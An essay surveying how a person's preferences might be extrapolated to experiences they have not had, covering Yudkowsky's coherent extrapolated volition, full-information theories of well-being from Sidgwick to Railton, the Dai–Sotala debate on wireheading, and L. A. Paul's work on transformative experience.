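# Extrapolating a person's preferences by simulating experiences they have not had

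## What it means to extrapolate a preference

Extrapolating a person's preference means predicting what they would want if their knowledge, reasoning or experience changed in a specified way. Moral philosophers have used the idea since the nineteenth century to say what is good for a person. Artificial intelligence researchers later adopted it as a way for a machine to help people who ask for something because of a mistaken belief. Extrapolation is most troublesome when the person lacks an experience, because people refuse or ignore many things they have never tried, and would want some of them if they knew what they were like.

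The simplest case involves no new experience. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what goal to give an advanced AI, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. The essay uses "volition" to mean what a person would decide if someone corrected their decision in stated ways. Here the correction is to supply one true belief, so Fred's volition is for box B even though his decision is for box A. The essay describes what goes wrong if Fred gets box A in several ways: he will be disappointed, he will look back and wish he had chosen B, he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and he would have picked B had he known. In Fred's case, all these descriptions point to the same box.

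Decision theory supplies a formula for the correction. Let s be a way the world might be, P(s) the probability the person gives it, and U(a, s) how much the person values the result of act a if s holds. The person picks the act with the highest value of

Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

Extrapolating Fred's preference means keeping his utility function U, replacing his beliefs P with true ones, and working out what he would then choose. Suppose the diamond is worth 100 to Fred, an empty box is worth nothing, and he thinks the diamond is in box A with probability 0.8. Box A scores 0.8 × 100 = 80 and box B scores 0.2 × 100 = 20, so he asks for A. The true probability for A is 0, which changes the scores to 0 for A and 100 for B, so he would ask for B if his beliefs were true, even though he values the diamond just as much as before.

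Nobody has a ready set of true beliefs to put into the formula, so an AI would have to use its own, as Yudkowsky said in a later comment on a LessWrong essay by crazy88 and a co-author. If someone is about to drink a glass of bleach, believing it is water, an accurate model of that person predicts that they will drink it. He proposes separating what the person ultimately values from what they believe, replacing their beliefs with the AI's picture of the world, and running the decision again, in which case they choose water. The result is only as good as the AI's information. In Fred's case, any AI that puts the chance of box A below one half will recommend B, so it can be fairly unsure and still help him. But an AI with worse information than Fred's would talk him out of a good choice. Whether the AI should do more than advise Fred is a separate question, and Yudkowsky thinks that an ordinary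 friend should stop if Fred hears the argument and still disagrees.

### Separating values from beliefs

Fred says what he wants and why. Most people just act, and their actions do not show which part comes from their values and which from their beliefs. The usual way to separate the two is Bayesian inverse planning, which *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) defines as inferring an agent's goals and beliefs by inverting a model of how the agent acts. A researcher specifies how a person with given values and beliefs would behave, then finds the values and beliefs that make the observed behaviour most probable.

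*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers what simulated people want from the routes they walk to lunch. In one episode the walker takes a long route to a vegetarian café, past a noodle shop that is closed. Perhaps the walker wanted noodles and did not know the shop was closed, or perhaps the walker was avoiding the temptation of a donut store on the short route. The program infers values, beliefs and biases together, because a taste for noodles explains the detour only if the walker was confident that the shop was open. When the researchers asked 40 people to explain the same walk in their own words, the top three kinds of explanation were the same for the people and the model. How to extrapolate the walker's preference depends on which explanation is right. If the walker wanted noodles, correcting the false belief about the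 shop removes the reason for the detour, whereas a walker who was avoiding donuts has no false belief to correct.

A system can also act on the decision a person would make with corrected beliefs. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) reports an experiment in which 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. The players crashed a lot, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The researchers' algorithm looked for the game physics under which each player's key presses would have made sense, inferred where the player was trying to go, and fired the thrusters that would take the craft there under the real physics. It thus kept the player's goal but replaced the mistaken beliefs about physics. Agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The algorithm had the advantage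 of learning the players' mistakes from tasks whose goals the researchers already knew. Even so, several sets of mistaken beliefs could explain the same play.

That last difficulty applies to any attempt to infer preferences from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), argue that a person's behaviour fits many pairs of values and planning errors, and that the true pair is not close to the simplest, so favouring simple explanations will not identify it. According to *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), a person's preferences can be deduced from their behaviour if one also knows how, and how far, they depart from rationality. Every method therefore has to assume something about how people go wrong. Gabriel makes a related point in *Artificial Intelligence, Values,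 and Alignment* (2020), which includes a person's instructions, revealed preferences, informed preferences and interests among the possible goals of alignment. An AI that serves informed preferences has to apply a "corrective lens" to the preferences it observes, and it cannot learn the right correction from observation alone.

Gabriel notes that behaviour also provides little information about choices a person has never faced. Using a language model does not by itself solve this problem for newer systems. The robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) has a language model predict what its human partner would do under each of a set of candidate goals, then compares the predictions with what the partner did. This can show which of the listed goals the partner has, but not how much the partner would like something that neither the robot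 nor the partner has any record of.

### An untried dessert

Suppose a person is choosing between two desserts. They know the first and value it at 6. They have never tried the second, and think it equally likely that they would value it at 2 or at 9. Its expected value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, which is less than 6, so they decline it. Their reasoning is sound, but an AI that knows they would value the second dessert at 9 would choose it.

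The AI would not need to be certain, because the untried dessert is a better choice than a sure 6 once the chance of a 9 exceeds four in seven, or about 57 per cent. The person would also have a reason to consult the AI. If they trusted it to tell them the truth, they would expect to eat the 9 half the time and the 6 otherwise, for an average of 7.5, compared with 6 if they decided alone.

This calculation resembles the one for Fred's boxes, but here the AI corrects a valuation. The diamond's location is a fact about the boxes, and Fred's valuation of diamonds was settled before anyone opened one. The 9 is itself a valuation. To make the formula work, we have to take a piece of U and treat it as part of P, so that "I would value this at 9" becomes a possible state of the world whose probability the AI can correct like any other. This assumes that the person's reaction is already a fact before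 the first spoonful, just as the diamond's location was before Fred chose. The dispute about extrapolating to new experiences is over that assumption.

For food, it seems harmless to assume that there is a single fact about what a person would prefer after trying it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, supposes that he would love pineapple if he tasted it but has no desire for it now, and says this lack of desire does not show that he wouldn't benefit from eating it. Most people would agree. He can easily find out by tasting pineapple, and doing so changes nothing else about him. But if an experience takes years and changes the person who has it, there may be no single fact about what they would prefer, or there may be several, depending on when one asks.

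Even the dessert case differs from the diamond case. Fred wanted whichever box held the diamond, but only some diners want whichever dessert they would rate highest. For them, the AI's answer is like telling Fred which box holds the diamond. Others order apple pie because they want apple pie. They might be glad afterwards that someone had talked them into the other dessert, but it is a further claim that they wanted it all along.

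### Full-information accounts

The idea that a preference carries more weight when the person knows what they are choosing between long predates AI. Sobel traces it to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges, on which if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option does more for the person's well-being. Philosophers developed this into the full-information account, according to which what is good for a person is what they would want if they were fully informed about the world and about what the options would be like.

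Henry Sidgwick stated a version of this idea in *Methods of Ethics* in 1874. Some ways of living lead a man to prefer a lesser good, and he may die content with it, so his good cannot be defined as whatever he ends up wanting. To avoid this problem, Sidgwick wrote, one would have to say that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he foresaw all the consequences of his possible actions and these were "adequately realised in imagination at the present point of time". The desire belongs to the present self, who has to imagine the future. Sidgwick immediately remarked that this was an elaborate and hypothetical construction.

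John Rawls (1971) identified a person's good with the plan they would choose after careful reflection, in which they reviewed "what it would be like to carry out these plans" (quoted in the definitions collected by crazy88 and the co-author). Sobel counts Richard Brandt (*A Theory of the Good and the Right*, 1979) among the philosophers who thought the ordinary concept of value was confused and offered such accounts as a defensible replacement. John Harsanyi (1982) required that the person have all the relevant factual information, reason with the greatest possible care, and be in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Peter Railton (1986) asked what the informed self would want the actual self to want, rather than what the informed self would want.

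These definitions differ in the knowledge they require. Harsanyi's "factual information" might be a list of facts that someone could hand to Fred. Sidgwick and Rawls want the person to imagine and understand how a course of life would go. A list of facts may not be enough for that, just as even a long list of facts about pineapple may leave someone not knowing how it tastes.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

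In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating the preferences of all humanity at once. Under his proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an advanced AI would act on what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster", were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up farther together. The AI would act on these wishes where they agree.

Only the first of these clauses, knowing more, repeats the diamond example. Thinking faster would help someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would realise after another week's thought that three ropes and a teddy bear are enough. The clause about being more the people we wish we were can remove a desire. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. The clause about growing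 up together accounts for how people influence one another. Coherence then limits what the AI does with the results by requiring strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes. This is not a majority vote, because a strong wish in 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, self-contradictory one in 60 per cent.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, reserves CEV for builders who are already extremely confident that they can align a superintelligence with a complicated goal, and advises against it for a first attempt. Nearly everybody, once extrapolated, might want no machine to turn them into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings, in which case the AI should leave the toppings alone. Presumably it should leave the dessert alone too. An earlier stage of the proposal, the extrapolation of one person, is more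 relevant to the dessert, but surprisingly, none of CEV's clauses mentions trying things. Arbital explains increased knowledge as knowledge of "declarative facts and expected outcomes", and it is not obvious whether the taste of pineapple counts as either.

Recent writers on alignment only partly accept CEV. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations, also goes from what people choose to some improved version of it, but objects that CEV cannot start until someone has solved the whole problem of extrapolation. It prefers a minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which almost any set of goals needs. *Positive Alignment* (2026) lists CEV as a precursor but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint.

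### Defining a person's good and estimating it

The philosophers wanted to define what is good for a person, while CEV is a way for an AI to find it out. crazy88 and the co-author emphasize this difference because it changes what counts as failure. A definition has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, and one absurd result is a reason to reject it. A method only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. In the dessert example, an AI that puts the value anywhere above 6 recommends the same dish as an AI that gets it exactly right, and a wrong recommendation does little harm.

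This makes the AI easier to design, but the designers still have to define what it is approximating. Yudkowsky's comment on crazy88's essay compares the problem to chess. Telling a programmer to make the machine play "good moves" gives them nothing to compute, but given a definition of a won position, they could in principle program perfect play, and so can try to approximate it. The moral theory that goes with CEV provides a definition for the AI's estimate, and it is very like the philosophers'. On LessWrong's account of the theory, "right" refers to the result of extrapolating a person's present way of making decisions. Nobody can carry out that extrapolation in full, but a trustworthy AI that ran an approximation would give the person real information about the result.

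Some critics doubt that there is anything to estimate. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) objects that pursuing CEV assumes a coherent set of underlying values exists to be discovered, and gives those values authority even when they serve only as a limit nobody can reach. The philosopher David Enoch raises a more pointed objection, which Sobel reports in order to answer. People replace a watch's battery because there is a correct time that does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, they would not have that reason to improve it. Similarly, if a person's wants are what make things good for them, it is hard to see why anyone should correct the wants first.

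Sobel replies with the example of an ice cream taste test. A careful tester who wants to know which flavour someone likes best will have them cleanse their palate between samples, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order. The tester need not have any idea which flavour ought to win. The precautions acquaint the taster with each flavour as it really is, so that they end up wanting the flavour itself and not a mistaken idea of it. This seems a good answer to Enoch, because it shows that one can inform a preference without believing in a good that exists apart from preferences. It gives less support to the assumption about the 9. The tester controls for hunger, order and the toothpaste someone used that morning because the same person reacts differently as these things change, and the tester decides which reactions to write down.

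## Choosing which hypothetical version of the person to ask

An AI could ask what the informed self would want, what the later self would want, or what the informed self would advise the present self to want. The informed self knows what the experience is like but is otherwise the same person. The later self has had the experience and been changed in whatever other ways it changes people. These questions are easy to confuse because they have the same answer in everyday cases. Someone who knew the taste of pineapple would want some, someone who had just eaten it would want more, and either would tell the present self to try it.

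Three ways of consulting a hypothetical version of a person can give three different answers. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* (Robertson, 2003) discusses Sobel's example of a food with a "singular taste", which people are glad to have tasted but never want to taste again. Suppose the food also contains an ingredient that gives anyone who eats it a mild craving for more, which lasts a month, and that a person who has never tried it refuses it because of the smell. How many helpings should they have this month? The informed self wants none, because it already knows the taste and the food has nothing else to offer. The later self has the craving and wants a helping every night. The informed self would advise the present self to have one, since the present self doesn't know the taste and learning it is worth a month of mild craving.

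Neither the present self nor the informed self wants the food. An AI that compared only these two preferences would leave the refusal alone, even though the person is refusing because of the smell and would be glad to have tried the food.

### Wireheading and anti-wireheading

In January 2010, Wei Dai and Kaj Sotala argued on LessWrong over the difference between the informed self and the later self. They were discussing wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain to produce pleasure or desire, apart from any activity or achievement. Another contributor had suggested that a friendly AI, one that acts for people's benefit, should put everyone in permanent bliss this way, and many readers said they did not want it. Dai asked how they could know that when they had never tried it. He suggested that a friendly AI might work out what they would prefer if they knew what wireheading felt like,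 and conclude that they would prefer to be wireheads. Similarly, he argued that someone who has never felt much pain might mistakenly accept a year of torture in exchange for a year of ordinary life.

Sotala (2010), in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, replied that no argument of this kind can work. The post at first credited Dai with a slightly different claim, that people would want to continue wireheading once they were wireheads, and much of it responds to that claim. Sotala's first objection is that they might not. Brains have separate systems for enjoying something and for seeking it out, and people often don't feel like doing things they know they would enjoy. According to Sotala, when rats compulsively pulled a lever to stimulate their own brains, the lever acted on their urge to seek, although they seemed to be addicted to pleasure. What a wirehead wants therefore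 depends on how a technician does the wiring, which could make someone want nothing else, not care whether it continued, or even enjoy every minute and want it to stop.

The second objection is a thought experiment that Sotala calls anti-wireheading. Someone rewires a person's brain so that they are in excruciating pain but try to stay in it, compulsively returning to it whenever it stops. The victim might now say they had been mistaken about not wanting this, but hardly anyone would think this made the rewiring acceptable. Sotala concludes that it makes no sense to say "I thought I wouldn't want this, but I tried it and realised I was wrong". Trying it altered the person's brain and so changed what they wanted, but it did not show that the earlier want was an error. People can be wrong about whether they will *like* something, but Sotala treats liking and wanting as separate.

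If that is right, any AI that extrapolates preferences has a problem. It could predict what people would want if they were more intelligent, but it could equally predict what they would want after any other change to their brains, so it needs some reason to prefer one change to another. The obvious test is whether the person would consent to the change now. Sotala thinks this test has pitfalls too, and gives the example of the anti-wirehead, who would presumably refuse a cure.

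Dai replied that Sotala was asking the wrong version of the person. When an AI asks whether someone would want anti-wireheading if they knew what it felt like, "the obvious answer is no". The answer is yes only if the AI asks the person after the rewiring, and Dai thought this was more like consulting someone with brain damage. To explain the difference, he listed eight ways a person's wants can change, mostly taken from a comment by a reader called Andreas, and suggested which are acceptable. Of the examples below, only brain damage comes from his list.

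| How the want changes | Dai's proposal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving a logical uncertainty | Acceptable | Working out which of two loans is cheaper from terms one has already read |
| Updating on new evidence | Acceptable | Learning that the diamond is in box B |
| Correcting a past computational error | Acceptable | Finding a slip in last year's budget |
| Forgetting information | It depends | Forgetting that a restaurant once made one ill |
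| Committing a new computational error | Unacceptable | Misplacing a decimal point in this year's budget |
| Unintentional physical modification | Unacceptable | Brain damage |
| Intentional physical modification | It depends | Taking medication to change one's mood |
| Anything else | It depends | |

Dai classified his own suggestion about wireheading as a case of new evidence. This answers the anti-wireheading example, because pain that feels unbearable is evidence against choosing it, and only the rewiring makes the victim seek the pain. The list is harder to apply to an experience that does several of these things at once. Eating the food with the singular taste provides new evidence about the taste and also physically produces a craving. To construct the informed self, an AI has to keep the evidence and leave out the craving, but in most experiences the two do not have separate causes.

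Other readers objected to the list itself. One said that nobody may rewire another person's brain in any way without their prior informed consent. Dai answered that he had never suggested forcing anyone, only that people who had not tried wireheading "perhaps shouldn't be so sure" that they would prefer to avoid it. Sotala was not certain it was all right to update a person's mind on true evidence if they did not want the update. These objections are to changing the actual person, so an AI that makes the change only in a model can avoid them until it acts on the result.

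### Knowing what it feels like

Sotala then accepted the list for the sake of argument and asked what kind of knowledge the AI would add. Some knowledge is abstract, such as the fact that people choosing a home underestimate how much travel time affects their happiness and overestimate how much space does. Someone who learns this and wants to be happy may choose a different home. But people who refused wireheading already knew in the abstract that it would be the best feeling they could ever have, so Dai must have meant felt knowledge, the sort the philosopher Thomas Nagel had in mind when he asked what it is like to be a bat.

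Sotala doubted that an AI could add felt knowledge to someone's mind without changing anything else. Remembering a happy time does not make a person as happy as they were then. The memory may bring back some of the happiness, a longing for it, bitterness that it is over, or not much at all, depending on the associations the person has built up around it. Sotala argued that if the AI simulated a person with only the knowledge added, that person would want exactly what they had wanted before.

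Dai replied with an example. Someone who likes the colour red has to choose between a red ice cream and a blue one, and has tasted neither. They are about to take the red one when a friendly AI predicts that they would choose the blue one if they knew what both tasted like. Dai thought that they should surely switch. Sotala agreed, but said that this was like the choice of a home. The person had always wanted the ice cream they would enjoy most, and the AI had told them which one it was. If they wanted the best ice cream they could have *so long as it was not blue*, they would keep the red one. Sotala compared that preference to wanting the best life one can have so long as the enjoyment does not come from wireheading.

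Dai also objected that people can know a feeling would be the best possible without knowing how good that is. Sotala granted that learning exactly how good it is might change some people's minds, though probably not many. Sotala also narrowed the claim about memory, saying that a memory of wireheading with no emotional or motivational associations would change nobody's preferences, because it would be the same information in a different format. Dai said that this resolved most of their disagreement.

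The narrower claim is close to true by definition. If the AI removes from a memory everything that could move a person, the memory will not move them, whether it is of pineapple or of wireheading. But the designer must still choose how much of an experience's pull to give the informed self. If the informed self gets none of it, no one will ever change their mind because of how something feels, and if it gets all of it, the AI has simulated the later self. The ice cream case avoids this choice only because the AI does not need to give anyone a memory. The person already wants the flavour they would enjoy most, so the AI can tell them how the tasting would go.

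### Refusals that already allow for the pleasure

Whether more information about wireheading would change someone's mind depends on why they refuse it. Suppose one person scores a life by adding up its pleasure and its activity. They give their present life 10 for pleasure and 50 for activity, and they expect wireheading to score 40 for pleasure and 0 for activity, so they refuse it by 60 to 40. If the pleasure would actually be worth 100, they have made a mistake by their own scoring, and Dai is right about them. Suppose another person thinks a life in which they do nothing is not worth having, however pleasant it is. Learning that the pleasure would be worth 100, or even 1,000, would not change this person's mind.

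Both people will say that they don't want to be wireheads, so the AI has to find out which kind of refusal each one is giving. Even a careful explanation may not settle this. Sotala objected to wireheading mainly because of the thought of "simply being and not doing anything else", and would object much less if one could be happy nearly all the time and still be motivated to do things. Activity clearly matters a great deal to Sotala, but Sotala does not say whether enough pleasure could make up for losing it.

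One commenter thought that a preference against wireheading was neurotic and that an AI would be right to fix it, as it would be right to fix a depressed patient. The AI would start with a small improvement to the person's mind, which they would welcome. They would then find the next improvement desirable, and so on, until they were just short of wireheading and could "clearly see" that it was the way to be. This argument is better than it looks because the person agrees at every step, whereas the victim of anti-wireheading never agreed to anything. But after the first step, each agreement comes from someone the earlier steps have changed, who is a little further each time from the person who refused.

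Another reader compared wireheading with sushi. One man does not want to try sushi, but a friend persuades, bribes or forces him to, and afterwards he eats it all the time. A second man does not want to try wireheading, but someone gets him to in one of the same ways, and afterwards he does not want to stop. On Sotala's view, neither man was mistaken. In ordinary language, though, it makes sense to say that the first man was mistaken about sushi, and much less sense to say that the second was mistaken about wireheading. The reader thought this was because more than enjoyment was at stake for the second man, and compared him to a committed vegetarian who is right not to want beef. When someone forces the vegetarian to eat it, he likes it so much that he cannot stop, although it causes him great distress.

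A further comment gives a simpler explanation. The man who refuses sushi wrongly expects to say "Yuck!", while the man who refuses wireheading correctly expects to enjoy it immensely. An AI can therefore check what the person expects, whether the refusal depends on that expectation, and whether the expectation is true. If the refusal depends on a false expectation, correcting it is no different in principle from telling Fred where the diamond is. This test doesn't rule out Dai's objection, since a man can correctly expect to enjoy something immensely and still underestimate how much. It also requires finding out what the refusal depends on, which in the food example is the smell.

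The title of Sotala's post claims more than the argument supports. As another commenter pointed out, wanting something tomorrow doesn't disprove a person's claim not to want it today, but the person could still be wrong about what they want today. Sotala agreed that people can be mistaken about their wants if the word is used in its broader, everyday sense. The argument still supports a useful warning for anyone building such an AI, which is that the later self's contentment is not enough to show that the present self was wrong.

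### From wants to advice

Asking the informed self instead of the later self deals with anti-wireheading, but it fails in a more ordinary case. crazy88 and a co-author imagine someone who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up the times. The fully informed version of this person already knows the times and has no desire to look them up. A simple full-information account therefore implies, absurdly, that looking up the times is not good for the film-goer.

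Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. Shope (1978) set out several versions of it, and according to Robertson he found it in a wide variety of contexts. The faulty definition in this case has the form:

*Doing X is good for a person if and only if, were the person fully informed, they would want to do X.*

When X is looking up the film times, the left-hand side is true and the right-hand side is false. The definition relies on imagining the person fully informed to find out something about them as they are, but becoming fully informed removes the ignorance that made it good for them to look up the times. Likewise, not having tasted the food is part of what makes it worth trying, and the informed self already knows the taste. Robertson explains that Sobel calls a reason "fragile" when the actual person has it but their fully informed version does not.

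Railton changed the question to avoid this. He starts with an actual person, A, and imagines an ideal version, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete information about himself and his circumstances. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual situation. His reason is essentially the film-times problem. A+ presumably wants no more information, because he already has it all, but he would still want to want it if he were back in A's place. Railton's question is about a desire for a desire, and Murphy (1999) notes that only Railton asks it, of the theorists he compares, including Sidgwick and Brandt.

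Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is homesick but also dehydrated, which he cannot tell from how he feels, and milk would make his stomach worse. His ideal version, Lonnie-Plus, knows this and how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids. Lonnie-Plus isn't ill and may not be thirsty, so Railton asks what he would want Lonnie to want, rather than what he would want to drink himself. He would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, which would also help with the homesickness. Railton thinks this is true because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances, including his ability to acquire new tastes, and Lonnie-Plus's opinion is a way of bringing those facts together.

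Railton also warned that the method can disturb what it measures. Giving a person enough information to find out their interests may change their psychology, and A+ may not be able to set aside his own present desires when he thinks about A. Even asking people about their preferences tends to affect their answers, so he thought anyone using the method would need a theory of these disturbances.

A philosophical theory can define the advisor as someone who never speaks to the person, but an AI that gives advice has to communicate it. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, shows how this can go wrong. His target is Kate Manne's theory, on which a person has a reason to do something only if an ideal advisor could reason with them and leave them motivated to do it. He imagines Ms. Introvert, who gets lonely without company but is exhausted by any conversation.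 She has not spoken to anyone for a long time, and has an excellent reason to call an old friend who is in town. But even a short talk with the ideal advisor would take away the desire for company that gave her this reason, and calling her friend would be the last thing she wanted. An AI that works with a model of Ms. Introvert can predict that she would benefit from the call without first talking to her, but it has to allow for its own message using up some of her patience for company.

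### The advisor's own values

Asking what an informed self would advise works for the film times because the right advice is obvious. The film-goer wants to see a film, and looking up the times is the way to do it. The right advice about an unfamiliar experience is less obvious, and in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues that Railton's question does not settle it. An advisor who knows everything about a person's situation does not thereby know what to want for them. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, that shows what John wants, but little about what is good for the neighbour. Likewise, if an informed self wanted a life of leisure for itself and a life of hard work for the present self, we would conclude that the informed self was being perverse, not that hard work was good for the present self.

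Shemmer objects to the natural fix, requiring the advisor to be benevolent, because being benevolent means trying to promote someone's well-being, which the theory was supposed to define. A more specific rule has the same problem. Suppose the informed self has drunk a lot of good wine and wants expensive bottles for itself. It might recommend everything it wants except what the present self, with a less experienced palate, would not enjoy enough to justify the price. This rule depends on an idea of what is worth enjoying, which the theory has not provided.

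The circularity is less of a problem for an AI that only has to estimate a person's good, because its designers can require the model of the informed self to be benevolent. But they have to define benevolence, and different definitions lead to different advice. In the food example, suppose one advisor values the new taste at 3 and the month of craving at -2, and so recommends a helping. Another agrees about the taste but values the craving at -5, and recommends refusing. Neither has made a factual mistake. The advice depends on the advisor's values, so asking for it is an improvement only if there is some way of deciding whose values those should be.

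Shemmer's own solution is to let the advisor recommend only what it can justify to the present self, or at least to someone the present self could reasonably trust. If a person is about to drink a glass of petrol, believing it is gin, the advisor can justify telling them not to, because they can see evidence of what is in the glass. But suppose someone has only ever had chocolate ice cream, and their advisor, the informed self, has tasted vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer thinks the advisor cannot justify recommending vanilla, because its preference comes from its own experience and vanilla is not a means to anything the present self wants.

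This seems too strict. Dai's ice cream eater wanted the flavour they would enjoy most, and the AI's prediction could help them get it. Shemmer would say that appealing to pleasure makes the theory circular, but people do want to enjoy their ice cream, even if that desire causes trouble for a definition of well-being. The restriction makes more sense for a person who wants chocolate because it is chocolate. Shemmer also says nobody could verify that the informed self's delight in a new food is the same delight the present self has felt before. But a person could have good evidence for an AI's predictions without comparing the two feelings, if the AI had been right about the last fifty dishes it told them they would like.

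Shemmer recognises that the restriction has awkward results. A man in the mood for an action film sees a good James Bond film, and watching it makes him wish he had chosen a drama. Most people would say the drama would have been better for him. But nothing he could have learned beforehand would have given him a reason to change his mind, so under Shemmer's rule his informed self could not have recommended it. Shemmer thinks we must give up either the theory or the intuition. An AI that predicts reactions might have known in advance that he would end up preferring the drama, and this is the kind of help that makes extrapolation attractive.

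Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, raises a related difficulty with the example of David, who is miserable in a foreign country and does not know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang asks how we could tell whether David's ideal version would want him to want to go. If only the ideal David can tell, Zhuang thinks that the theory rests on the ideal David's unexplained desires and becomes circular. If we can tell because David is already a music fan, the answer depends on his present desires, so it is not the objective fact that Railton was looking for. This approach also leaves out people who have never listened to music but would love it. If we can tell because David would become a fan once he was fully informed, it is unclear why that should matter to him now, when he may have no feeling for music.

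An AI can rely on David's present desires because it does not need an objective theory of value. Relying on the desires of the David who would become a fan is harder to justify, because the actual David has not had the experience that would make him one. It helps to ask which David would be at the festival. If David would enjoy himself as soon as the band started, the AI has found something that the actual David can benefit from. If only an ideal David with a trained ear would enjoy it, sending the actual David would be like buying him the expensive wine, which he could not appreciate.

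Any answer still needs someone's values to weigh the enjoyment against its drawbacks, and the present self's values are the most natural candidates. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, defends the advisor model partly because it is tied to the actual person's psychology. Yudkowsky takes a similar view in his comment on crazy88's essay. He would rather have the AI model how his *current* values judge future experiences, including what he currently thinks about acquiring new desires and having them fulfilled. He doesn't think the judgment a person would make after living a life is always the right one, since a version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea.

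On this approach, the AI can predict the later self's reaction without obeying it. It uses the person's present values to weigh both their craving for the food with the singular taste and how glad they would be to have tried it. The AI would advise someone who collects new tastes to try the food and someone who hates cravings to avoid it, even if the food would affect them both in exactly the same way.

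## Whether an experience can be judged by someone who has not had it

An AI that advises someone about an untried experience has to put a value on something that person has never felt. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot do this for themselves by thinking about what the experience would be like. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire, through a painless bite. All your friends have accepted and love their new lives, but they say they can't explain it to a human. You have no idea what their lives are like, so you cannot compare them with your own.

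In a talk on the same subject, Paul illustrates the problem with a choice of breakfast in Thailand. You can have ripe pineapple, which you like, or durian, which you have never tried. Some people call durian the king of fruits and others find it repulsive. You can't choose the taste you prefer, because you know only one of them. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) applies this to having a first child. People are supposed to decide by reflecting on what parenthood would be like for them, but they can't know this because nothing they have done is similar enough.

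*Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* (Cath 2022) sets out the core of the argument as the first three steps below. The last two steps complete the argument.

1. You can know what an experience is like only if you have had it.
2. You can put even an approximate value on what it is like only if you know what it is like.
3. So you can put an approximate value on what it is like only if you have had it.
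4. You can rationally choose or refuse an experience because of what it would be like only if you can put an approximate value on what it would be like.
5. So you cannot rationally choose or refuse a new experience because of what it would be like.

The conclusion applies equally to someone who stays childless because parenthood sounds awful and to someone who has a child because it sounds wonderful. It does not apply to choices made for other reasons, such as the price of durian or the wish to pass on one's genes.

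If Paul is right, some people cannot do the kind of calculation used for the untried dessert, where the diner thought values of 2 and 9 equally likely. Paul allows such estimates for an unusual seafood dish, because the diner has eaten good and bad seafood before. But someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite, a salty Australian spread, does not know how intense the pleasure or disgust would be, and so cannot assign values to them. Cautious rules for choosing without probabilities, such as taking the option with the least bad worst outcome, do not help, because they need values too.

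Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches something that only it can teach, and personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences or how they experience being themselves. A transformative experience in the full sense does both. Tasting durian for the first time usually does only the first, while becoming a vampire or a parent may do both. More information could in principle fill the gap in knowledge, but it would not resolve the problem raised by a change in preferences. A new parent may care less about their career than before, and someone who foresaw this perfectly would still have to decide which set of priorities to go by. The five steps above depend only on the gap in knowledge.

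### What Mary learns

The first premise draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and the brain from black-and-white books and television. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson meant the story to challenge physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Paul takes from it only that Mary could not have known what red was like before she saw it.

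Lewis (1988) argues in *What Experience Teaches* that Mary gains not a fact but the ability to remember, imagine and recognise the experience of seeing red. Most philosophers take this to mean that no factual knowledge is involved, but Schwarz's *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not* warns that this reading depends on what Lewis meant by "information".

Paul doesn't have to settle what kind of knowledge Mary gains, but the answer matters to anyone designing an AI to extrapolate preferences. If Lewis is right, knowing how pineapple tastes is an ability rather than one of the declarative facts that CEV would add to what people know, so a model of an informed self would need that ability as well as new facts. The AI itself might not need the ability. An AI that has never tasted pineapple cannot imagine the taste, but it could still know everything relevant to whether a particular person will like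 it.

### Two senses of "knowing what it is like"

People often say they know what something is like without having done it. Cath grades knowledge of what an experience is like by its source. A soldier who has been to war has gold knowledge of war, and someone who has only read about it or listened to soldiers has bronze. An ambulance officer who reads a soldier's memoir has silver if she can connect what it describes to her own work with traumatic injuries and people in shock.

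Cath argues that Paul's argument uses "know what it is like" in two senses. If the phrase means gold knowledge, the first premise is true by definition, but the second becomes the strong claim that no amount of reading, conversation or similar experience could support even a rough estimate of value. If silver or bronze knowledge is enough, the second premise is plausible but the first is false, because the ambulance officer has silver knowledge of war without having fought. Paul therefore needs a further reason to think that only gold knowledge is enough.

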